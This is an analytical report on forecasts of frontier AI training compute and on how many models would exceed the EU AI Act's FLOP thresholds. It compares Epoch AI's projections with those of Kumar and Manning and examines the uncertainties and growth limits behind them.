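The investment figures are hard to reconcile with the headline growth rate. Epoch AI describes the median scenario as training compute continuing to grow 4.6 times a year until 2030. But if investment tripled every year from $3 billion at the start of 2025, it would pass $200 billion in late 2028 and $700 billion by the start of 2030. A rise from $3 billion to $200 billion over those five years is growth of only 2.3 times a year. Combined with the trends in price-performance and duration, that makes about 3.4 times a year for training compute. The path's end point of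 $200 billion therefore implies noticeably slower average growth than the headline rate, and anyone using the path as a baseline should take the value for each year instead of compounding 4.6.

By early 2026, power did not seem to be limiting the largest training runs. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's AI chips together needed over 10 gigawatts, while the May 2025 model had projected that training notable models would need about 1 gigawatt that year.

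Run length has an economic limit as well. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. An earlier start gives a longer run, but a later start allows the developer to use better chips and algorithms. If the two together improve at a continuous rate *r* per year, a run of length *L* achieves a result proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

which is greatest when L = 1/r. With algorithms improving 3 times a year and hardware price-performance 1.35 times, *r* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4. The best length is then about 0.71 years, which agrees with the 8.6 months that Epoch AI reports. Its interval runs from 6 to 14 months, mainly because nobody knows the pace of algorithmic progress very well. Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and would reach the limit in May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September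 2029 is plausible.

Construction time may slow growth before any absolute limit does. Epoch AI estimates that companies can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but need one to two years for a new data centre, two to three for a very large one with its own power plant, and four to five for a new cutting-edge chip factory. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars before they see returns from the previous step, so longer construction also delays the next investment decision. The trend implies a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but on this reasoning it would arrive around 2035.

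That 2025 estimate covers a company's whole stock of chips. Epoch AI thought the largest training run could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave training a bigger share of their chips. It also acknowledged that construction can go much faster than usual. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus cluster, which had over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, in line with an earlier projection. That is growth of about 1.6 times a year, roughly half the rate assumed for the largest single cluster in the May 2025 model. The largest cluster can grow faster than total spending for some time, because it starts as a small share of the total, but not forever. Similarly, Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic could rapidly increase their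 share of the world's AI compute over the next few years, but that further scaling at that pace would then require AI to transform the economy.

Data movement could also limit growth, because chips in a large cluster have to exchange data constantly and at some size would spend too much time doing so. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* places this problem past 10^28 FLOP, although developers might avoid it by processing much more data between exchanges. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, it will reach 10^28 FLOP in mid-2027. None of these limits gives a firm date for a slowdown, but several fall in 2027 or soon after, so extending the current growth rate to 2030 needs more justification than extending it only to 2027.

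### The break at GPT-5

GPT-5 was already a difficult case for the trend. Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about a hundred times as much training compute as the last. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

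Post-training explains this. It is the stage in which developers refine a model after pre-training, now largely through reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most language models used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could perform similarly. The numbers are rough, and the saving varies between tasks.

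OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the computing power for experiments at that scale, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. So OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as far as it could.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training in the $22 million example would cost as much as pre-training after four months, and further increases would then make the whole run noticeably bigger. Epoch AI therefore predicted that "GPT-6" would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and that total training compute would return to its trend, "though perhaps not for long".

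GPT-5 was smaller, but that does not necessarily make a baseline for the frontier run wrong. xAI had released Grok 4 a month earlier, and the largest runs were still growing about 5 times a year. However, the connection between the largest models and the best ones had weakened. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while some larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform them. For part of that period, a regulator who used the largest run to find the most capable models would have misidentified them.

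Erben and colleagues likewise warn that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, because developers also improve models with synthetic data, reinforcement learning and extra computation when the model answers a question. They add that frequent updates make it hard to distinguish a new model from a modified one. If developers mostly improve existing base models instead of training larger ones, the largest training run could stay the same size for a year or more while capabilities advance. Record-keeping can also obscure these improvements. For instance, Epoch AI counts the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its base model, V3, as one model.

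The shift also makes total spending a poor guide to the largest run, because a company could double its stock of chips without training a larger model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that at all three companies it studied, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, most research compute went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Serving users also takes a growing amount of compute. Epoch AI's June 2026 brief found that demand for model output appeared to be rising much faster than the capacity to supply it.

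### What is known about the models of 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is the obvious test of Epoch AI's prediction. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said its training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). The chips are from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, according to Artificial Analysis, and the length of the run does not seem to be public.

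The hardware method from the first section can still give a range. A Grace Blackwell GPU has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak during pre-training. If 100,000 of these GPUs ran at that rate for two to six months, the total would be between 2 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout could double the upper figure. The total would be lower if reinforcement learning made up a large share of the run, because Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5 to 20 per cent of their peak during that stage.

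Growth of four to five times a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would put the largest training run at 2.5 to 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. To reach that, Astra would need either considerably more than 100,000 GPUs or a long run on efficient chips with 8-bit arithmetic. This is a weak reason to suspect that Astra fell below the trend, because it may not have been the largest run of the year and every input except the approximate number of chips is a guess. At the low end of the estimates for Astra, it would have used less compute than Grok 4.

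In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well its base models (models before post-training) predict text they have not seen. Predictions are measured by log-perplexity, where lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

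This is consistent with a pause in pre-training followed by a return to it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the improvement began with GPT-5.3. But the figures don't show how much compute OpenAI used, because better algorithms and data lower perplexity just as larger runs do. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, but doesn't separate the effects of the two. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden bend in the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

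As of late November 2026, there appears to be no published FLOP estimate for any closed frontier model released that year. This gap has been growing for some time. Epoch AI had compute estimates for only 44 of the 70 notable base models it recorded for 2023. In 2025, Erben and colleagues complained that DeepSeek was the only company building reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute.

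Missing data make the baseline's level uncertain, because everything after July 2025 is extrapolation, and may also bias its slope. Developers of closed models disclose the least, and those models are often the largest, so a line fitted to public data could show a slowdown that did not happen. Filling the gaps with estimates that assume the old growth rate would hide a real slowdown and make the line appear to fit better.

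Outsiders can partly get around this by estimating how many chips each company has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does so for five leading developers. These estimates set only a loose upper limit on the size of their training runs, because final runs use a minority of research compute and the share varies between companies. The European Commission has better information, because developers must notify it of models above its threshold. A baseline built on those notifications could be more accurate than any public one, but outsiders could check it only if the Commission published at least the totals.

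## How many models would a fixed threshold cover?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that, if recent trends continue, about 165 models will have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and about 80 will have passed 10^26. These are medians, with 90 per cent intervals of 103 to 306 and 45 to 148. In the other detailed forecast, published by Epoch AI in May 2025, the number of models above 10^26 grows faster. There is too little public data to test either forecast beyond mid-2025. Both forecasts count models, so the number of companies or legal notifications could be quite different.

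### Dividing up a compute budget

To get from a compute path to a number of models, Kumar and Manning treat each year's computation as a budget and divide it up in five steps:

1. They project all the compute that goes into AI, including the compute for running models. It grows about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of two rather different estimates.
2. They assign 40 per cent of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, to training models that developers release. The rest goes to serving users, experiments and other work.
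3. They choose what share of this training budget the largest run takes. The share varies between 5 and 50 per cent across simulations, with more weight on low values because they expect more companies to train at the largest scale.
4. They divide the budget among models of different sizes, using a rule fitted to data from 2017 to 2023.
5. They draw models at random from each size range until that range's budget is spent, and count those above each threshold.

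They run the whole procedure 1,000 times to get the medians and intervals. The rule in the fourth step is

share of compute used by models up to size *m* = (*m* / largest model)^*k*

In the historical data, *k* was between about 0.9 and 1.1. If *k* is 1, models up to a tenth of the size of the largest use 10 per cent of the compute, and models within a factor of ten of the largest use the other 90 per cent. Models in the next tenfold range down use 9 per cent, and those in the range below that use 0.9 per cent.

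Google's Gemini Ultra was the largest model of 2023, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That was 37 per cent of the 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP used by all the models in the data that year. The last column estimates the number of models in each range by dividing the compute in that range by a typical model size, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. Kumar and Manning use the same shortcut in a simplified example.

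| Model size (FLOP) | Share of compute | Compute (FLOP) | Implied number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 | 90% | 1.22 × 10^26 | 8 |
| 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 | 8.6% | 1.16 × 10^25 | 7 |
| 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 | 1.0% | 1.36 × 10^24 | 9 |
| 5 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^22 | 0.11% | 1.43 × 10^23 | 9 |
| 5 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^21 | 0.011% | 1.51 × 10^22 | 10 |

The data contain 11 models from 2023 in the top range, slightly more than the shortcut estimates. About 70 per cent of that range is above 10^25 on a logarithmic scale, so the shortcut suggests that five or six models are above the EU's threshold, while the data contain four.

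Each range contains about the same number of models because the budget and the typical model size both shrink about tenfold from one row to the next. That number depends heavily on the largest run's share of the budget, because a smaller share leaves room for more models of nearly that size. In Kumar and Manning's simplified example, each range holds about 56 models if the largest run takes 5 per cent of the budget, but only about five if it takes half.

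### Why the count speeds up

This even spread also explains the shape of the forecasts. Suppose developers release 15 models a year in each tenfold range of training compute, which is close to Kumar and Manning's median for the range just below the largest run. About 15 new models then exceed the threshold in a year when the largest run is ten times the threshold, and about 30 when it is a hundred times. If the largest run grows 4.1 times a year, it rises by about 0.6 of an order of magnitude annually, so the number of new models above the threshold should increase by about nine each year.

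The forecasts for 10^25 roughly follow this pattern. The median total rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45, 77, 117 and 165 at the end of the next four years, which means 22 new models in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48. Growth is faster than linear because the number of new models rises each year, but slower than exponential because the percentage increase falls, from 96 per cent in 2025 to 41 per cent in 2028. A regulator would therefore fall behind if it added the same number of examiners every year, but would soon have too many if it doubled its staff every year.

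The same process starts later at higher thresholds. Kumar and Manning's median projection is two models above 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 and 27 at the end of 2028. Raising a threshold tenfold therefore delays the accelerating growth in the number of models by a few years.

### Sampling from past model sizes

Epoch AI projects the number of models and then assigns each one an amount of training compute, whereas Kumar and Manning start with a compute budget and work out how many models it could train. The number of new notable models with known training compute has grown by 18 per cent a year since 2010. Epoch AI extrapolates this trend to 2030, with 61 new models in 2025.

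Epoch AI bases the projected sizes of models on notable models from 2010 to 2024. It measured how far each was above or below the trend for its time, then rescaled the results so that the largest run equals 1. Most models are far smaller than the largest, and a few are close to it. Epoch AI then adjusts the top of this distribution so that a chosen number of models have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. In the median scenario, this number grows by 11 per cent a year and reaches 11 in 2030. To estimate how many models a threshold would cover in a given year, Epoch AI draws the projected number of models from the distribution and multiplies their relative sizes by the projected compute of the largest run.

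Epoch AI's model caps the number of new models above a threshold at the total number of new models. This cap matters by 2030, when 10^26 FLOP will be about average for a notable model. Kumar and Manning set no such cap, but the AI models they project can never use more compute than the budget allows. Epoch AI only checked its total compute afterwards, against projections of available power.

The dates need some care in any comparison. Epoch AI projects 80 models above 10^26 "by 2028", and Kumar and Manning project 81 for 2028, which looks like almost perfect agreement. But Epoch AI appears to mean the start of the year, since it gives its 2027 figure both as "by 2027" and as "by the start of 2027". Kumar and Manning mean the end of the year. With the dates aligned, the medians for 10^26 are:

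| Date | Kumar and Manning (90% interval) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | not stated |
| End of 2029 | not projected | 235 |

Epoch AI's projection is higher every time, and by the end of 2027 its median is almost at the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. Both studies project that a fixed threshold of 10^26 will cover dozens of models within about two years of the first one, but they differ by about a year on when it will cover 80. Because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used independent data.

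### Testing the methods on past years

Kumar and Manning tested their method by retrodicting the number of models above 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP for each year from 2020 to 2023. All twelve actual counts fell inside their 90 per cent intervals. At the end of 2023, for example, there were 54 models above 10^23, and the method gave a median of 54 and an interval of 36 to 128.

They call this considerable evidence that their forecasts will also hold, but that seems too generous. They fitted the rule for dividing up compute to 2017–2023, so the parameters being tested were set partly using data from the test years. In four of the twelve cases, the actual count and both ends of the interval were zero. The other eight are not independent, since the totals are cumulative and the count for 2023 includes every model from 2022. Some of the inputs, such as the largest run's share, are based on only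 six or seven yearly values.

The year 2024 is a somewhat better test, because Kumar and Manning left it out of the fit. They give a median of 23 models above 10^25 at the end of that year, and Epoch AI had found 24. But they set the largest model of 2024 to its known size, which removed one of the main sources of error.

Epoch AI held back later data more strictly. It fitted its model to data up to 2022, then to data up to 2019, and each time predicted how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions from 2022 were off by 5 models on average, and those from 2019 by 8.5. An average error of 8.5 is fairly good for a forecast from before GPT-3 and the language models that followed. However, both tests predict 2024, so they do not show whether the model would have done as well in other years. They also used a simplified version of the model that extended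 the compute trend directly, so they did not test the projection of investment, hardware and run length behind the published forecast.

### Forecasts and known models

The best public count is Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. To compile it, Epoch AI reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware, searched benchmark leaderboards for high scores, and looked at the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It found 33 models, plus 22 others that it thinks are below the threshold but cannot rule out. As of November 2026, the newest models on the list still date from mid-2025.

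The 33 models listed in mid-2025 almost exactly match Kumar and Manning's projection, since the midpoint between their medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34. If all 22 doubtful models belonged on the list, the number would be 55. The match hardly tests the forecast, because Kumar and Manning already knew of about 30 such models when they published it in April 2025.

The count is also uncertain. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores, using the relation between scores and compute in models where both are known. It tested this method by withholding the known compute figures for some models and estimating them from the models' scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B,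 the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

The known number of models above 10^26 FLOP is well below both medians for the end of 2025, which were seven for Kumar and Manning and ten for Epoch AI. The list has two such models, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 is a third.

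Undisclosed compute could account for the difference. Eight models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. If all eight had used more than 10^26 FLOP, the known total would be 11, the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. That is unlikely, because the eight include models from 2024, when Epoch AI knew of none above 10^26. But one or two of the eight may have exceeded that level, and the total includes no models from the second half of 2025 except Grok 4.

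Another possible explanation is that companies trained fewer very large models than the forecasts assumed. Transformer reported that leading companies were spending a lot of their compute on experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a long run. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A company that saw this had less reason to train above 10^26 FLOP. Public data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The difference matters a great deal to a regulator, who would have more work than the public count suggests if the models exist but are hidden, and less if they were never trained.

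For the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning's median is 77 models above 10^25, with an interval of 51 to 119, and the two medians for 10^26 are 24 and 30. No public count seems recent enough to compare with these. One input is easier to check. Kumar and Manning's lower growth estimate assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25 times a year, and Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard shows the computing power of newly sold chips growing 2.5 times a year. The two measures differ, but they suggest that the hardware assumption was about right. The same estimate also assumes that AI companies put 1.5 times as much of that stock to use each year, which chip sales data can't test.

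An older forecast shows that the largest run is easier to predict than the number of models that will pass a threshold. On a page about large-scale models, Epoch AI expected the top models to pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. Grok-3 passed that level in February 2025. One well-documented model is enough to confirm the crossing, whereas a count requires a compute estimate for every model near the threshold.

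### The models that nobody lists

Both studies include only notable models in their projections. Models near the frontier nearly always qualify, partly because Epoch AI includes any model that cost more than a million dollars to develop, but smaller models often do not. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had the specific compute estimates that its projection uses. At this threshold, which is far below the frontier, the real number of models was therefore about four times the number in the projection's data.

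Missing data affects a fixed threshold more every year. In 2023, 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier, and the data probably missed few models above it. Kumar and Manning's median projection has three models above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, which would put the EU's 10^25 threshold three orders of magnitude below the largest runs. In 2025, the data on notable models became very incomplete at roughly that distance below the largest runs.

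Kumar and Manning tried to correct for this by giving smaller models a larger share of the compute, with *k* between 0.5 and 0.7. This raises the median number of models above 10^25 at the end of 2028 from 165 to 359, and the median number above 10^26 from 81 to 113. The correction makes little difference at the end of 2025, when it gives 49 models above 10^25 instead of 45. They do not know how large the correction should be, and this was the stronger of the two they tried. They suggest that planners can partly protect themselves by considering the whole 90 per cent interval of the main forecast. But the corrected median of 359 is above the top of that interval, 306, so a regulator should not treat 306 as the worst case.

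The forecast would miss many models trained at 10^25 in 2028, despite the condition about cost. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^25 run cost $7 million in 2024. If computing becomes 1.4 times cheaper each year, that falls to nearly $2 million in 2028, still enough to make the model notable on cost alone. But the forecast assumes that the pattern of 2017–2023 continues, and in those years a model three orders of magnitude below the frontier cost far less than a million dollars and could easily go unlisted.

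### Models, companies and notifications

A threshold covers far fewer companies than models. Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and 19 of those models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A regulator that examines each model needs enough staff for 33 evaluations, but it deals with only 12 developers on matters such as security or incident reporting. Neither study forecasts the number of developers, which Epoch AI names as a priority for future work.

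Some of the listed models may also fall outside a given law. The AI Act applies only to models on the EU market, and four of the 33 come from the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai, which may not offer all of them there. Kumar and Manning add that the Act might not cover models released before its duties began in August 2025. They were also unsure whether video generators such as OpenAI's Sora would count as general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines, published three months after their paper, suggest that video generators normally will.

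Both forecasts are cumulative, so they include models that developers have since withdrawn. Developers replace their models often, so many of the projected 165 will probably be unavailable by 2028. The yearly number of new models, 48 in 2028 on the median forecast, may be a better guide to how many evaluations a regulator will have to start.

Both studies' forecasts would be higher if they included modified models, which a developer or another company makes by training an existing model further. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that takes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 1.1 × 10^25 of its own becomes the provider of a new model. The company would have to notify the Commission, but neither forecast would include the model. Such cases could become common if reinforcement learning keeps growing, and frequent updates make them hard for outsiders to count.

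The Commission could add more models by designating some below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Successful challenges by providers would remove some models from the list.

The threshold may change how many models exceed it. Kumar and Manning note that companies might release fewer models in a market where exceeding the threshold brings extra duties, and neither forecast allows for this. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would give outsiders their first direct comparison with the forecasts. If the list were shorter than projected, they would still have to work out whether developers had trained fewer large models or kept some out of Europe.

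## How much does the result depend on the projection chosen?

How much the projection matters depends on what the regulator uses it for. If a regulator sets a threshold three years ahead as a fixed fraction of the largest projected training run, assuming that compute grows sixfold a year gives a threshold eight times higher than assuming it grows threefold. The number of models above a low fixed threshold varies much less with the growth rate and depends more on how many models developers release and how large they are.

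### How errors build up

If the largest run today uses C₀ FLOP and this grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it uses

C(t) = C₀ × g^t

Setting this equal to a threshold T and solving for *t* gives the time until the largest run reaches the threshold:

t = ln(T / C₀) / ln g

If the starting value C₀ is double the true value, the whole path is too high by a factor of two, whether after one year or ten. An error in the growth rate, however, compounds. If an analyst projects that compute will grow by a factor of ĝ each year and it actually grows by a factor of *g*, the projection is wrong by a factor of (ĝ / g)^t after t years.

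The following illustrative example starts from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and uses three growth rates. The middle rate comes from Epoch AI's median scenario, and the highest is the top of its 90 per cent interval for frontier language models. The lowest is below that interval, but growth could fall that far if training runs stop getting longer or the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's AI compute.

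| Growth per year | Years to reach 10^28 FLOP | Largest run after three years | Threshold at one tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.9 × 10^28 | 4.9 × 10^27 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.1 × 10^29 | 1.1 × 10^28 |

The crossing dates are only about a year apart, while the thresholds differ eightfold. The dates are also more sensitive to a slowdown than to an acceleration of the same proportion, because ln *g* is in the denominator. Lowering *g* from 4.6 to 3 delays the crossing by nine months, but raising it to 6 brings the crossing forward by less than four.

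Over short periods, the starting value can matter more than the growth rate. If a projection assumes growth of 4.6 times a year, it takes about 1.6 years to be off by a factor of two if actual growth is 3, and 2.6 years if it is 6. Until then, a twofold error in the starting value, C₀, is the larger problem. The two errors are hard to separate at present because the latest estimate of the frontier is for Grok 4, released in July 2025, so today's starting value must itself be projected. Projecting to November 2026 puts the largest run at 2.2, 3.8 or 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP for growth rates of 3, 4.6 and 6 respectively.

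Real training runs also do not follow a smooth curve. If training compute had grown fourfold each year from Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it would have reached 10^26 FLOP in mid-2024 and 2.5 × 10^26 by February 2025. Grok-3, the first model above 10^26, came out that February, about eight months later than this path implied, but it used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the path's value for that date.

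Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much such irregularities add to forecast errors. They treat progress as a random walk with drift. Each year's change in the logarithm is an average rate plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. A straight line fitted to past data, by contrast, treats each deviation as temporary. If the forecaster estimates the average rate from *m* past yearly changes, and the shocks have standard deviation *K*, the mean squared error after *τ* years is

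K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The *τ* term comes from the accumulated shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the growth rate exactly. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from the error in the estimated rate. If there are five past changes and a typical year differs from the average by a factor of 1.5 (*K* = 0.4, an assumed value), the typical forecast error is a factor of 1.9 after one year, 2.6 after two and 3.5 after three.

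Farmer and Lafond tested the approach by making thousands of forecasts from past dates in the cost records of 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as they had calculated, once they allowed for shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next. But they studied unit costs, none of which changed as quickly as frontier training compute. The fastest to change, the cost of DNA sequencing, fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. They also found that faster-improving technologies tended to improve more erratically, so the assumed *K* may be too low for training compute.

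### Why counts are less sensitive

In the last section, models were spread fairly evenly across orders of magnitude of training compute. If developers release *n* new models a year in each tenfold range, the number above a threshold T is roughly

n × log₁₀(C(t) / T)

Because the count depends on the logarithm of the largest run, a large error in the projected frontier causes a proportionally much smaller error in the count. With 15 models per range, the three growth rates in the example give about 32, 40 and 46 new models above 10^26 FLOP in the third year. The largest run is eight times larger at the highest growth rate than at the lowest, but the count is less than 50% higher. An error in *n*, the number of models per range, changes the count by the same percentage.

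The count depends much more on the growth rate when the threshold is close to the frontier. For a threshold of 10^28, the same three rates give about 2, 10 and 16 models. A regulator with an old, low threshold can therefore get a usable count from a rather poor growth forecast, but one that keeps its threshold near the frontier needs a better forecast.

Kumar and Manning reran their model with different assumptions, and the results fit this pattern. The growth rates in the table come from how they weighted their two estimates of AI compute growth. All counts are totals for the end of 2028, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

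| Assumption | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast, growth of about 4.1 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |
| Growth of about 3.7 | 150 (88 to 268) | 64 (34 to 123) | 15 (2 to 37) |
| Growth of about 4.9 | 195 (115 to 363) | 101 (58 to 189) | 41 (21 to 77) |
| Largest run tends to take a bigger share | 137 (88 to 287) | 68 (39 to 142) | 26 (12 to 51) |
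| More compute goes to training | 221 (132 to 380) | 105 (59 to 183) | 40 (20 to 77) |

If AI compute grows 4.9-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold, the amount in 2028 is about three times as large. With the faster growth, the median number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only 1.3 times as large, but the number above 10^27 FLOP is 2.7 times as large.

The share of compute that goes to the largest run mainly affects the count at the lower threshold. If Kumar and Manning treat every share between 5 and 50 per cent as equally likely, instead of favouring low ones, the typical share is larger and less compute is left for other models. The median number of models above 10^25 then falls by 28. The median above 10^27 hardly changes, because there are fewer large models but the largest are bigger.

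The last row replaces Kumar and Manning's assumption that 30 to 40 per cent of AI compute goes to training released models. It uses figures from GATE, another Epoch AI model, which start at 90 per cent and fall to 70. Kumar and Manning suggest that GATE's figures may include experiments as training, which would explain part of the gap. Their paper prints the same results for a different variant, the weaker of their two corrections for unlisted models, so one set must be a mistake. The results probably come from the GATE variant, because the median for 2024 doubles from 23 to 46, about what one would expect when the share of compute used for training more than doubles.

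All these alternative medians fall within the main forecast's intervals, but the 10^25 median with the stronger correction for unlisted models falls outside them. On this evidence, planners should worry more about whether the data include all the relevant models than about the exact growth rate.

### Changing several assumptions at once

Epoch AI varies its assumptions more widely in two alternative scenarios, which it describes as plausible extremes. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints. Companies finish the clusters already under construction, but investment then levels off, and only one or two developers keep investing at that level. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many companies train near the frontier.

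| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

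The aggressive projection gives eight or nine times as many models as the conservative one at both dates. The absolute gap, which matters more to a regulator that has to hire examiners, grows from about 70 models to 467.

Epoch AI does not say how likely each scenario is. It notes that it combined low investment with high concentration because they give the lowest count, and that the two need not occur together. The 80 per cent intervals around each scenario account only for uncertainty in hardware price-performance, run length and the distribution of compute among models. They leave out the three inputs that distinguish the scenarios, so the interval around the median scenario is much too narrow to measure overall uncertainty.

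Some of the difference comes from fitting different curves to much the same history. For the number of notable models per year, the median scenario extends exponential growth of 18 per cent. The conservative scenario extends a straight line that rises by three or four models each year. The line fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than the exponential, but the exponential fits better if the data start in 2000. The aggressive scenario assumes that the small decline since 2021 is only a delay in recording models, and extends the 25 per cent growth of 2010 to 2021. Statistical fit does not determine which curve to use, and by 2030 the choice changes the number of new models by a factor of more than four.

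Epoch AI varied each input from its lowest to its highest value, one at a time, and measured the effect on the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The assumed number of models close in compute to the largest run has a very large effect at first but little by 2030, because from 2028 the frontier is well past 10^26 FLOP in every scenario and most models above the threshold are no longer near the frontier.

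The total number of models becomes more important over the same period, as 10^26 FLOP goes from a frontier amount of compute to an average one. The distribution of compute among models matters throughout. Epoch AI found no clear trend in its shape, but it varies a lot between years, and using an unusual year can change the projected count by up to a factor of two. Investment has a smaller but still significant effect, while hardware efficiency and run length hardly matter.

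This ranking depends on how widely Epoch AI varied each input. Epoch AI puts the uncertainty in hardware efficiency and run length at a factor of 3 to 10, and in investment at a factor of about 300 by 2030, although its scenario values of $30 billion and $1 trillion differ by a factor of only 33. The ranking also applies only to the 10^26 threshold. If a regulator kept raising its threshold to stay just below the largest training run, the number of models near that run would presumably matter every year.

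Erben and colleagues give by far the widest range, forecasting a total of between 25 and 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP. Some of that spread is growth over a year, because the forecasts are for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. But Kumar and Manning's 90 per cent intervals run only from 32 models at the end of 2025 to 119 at the end of 2026.

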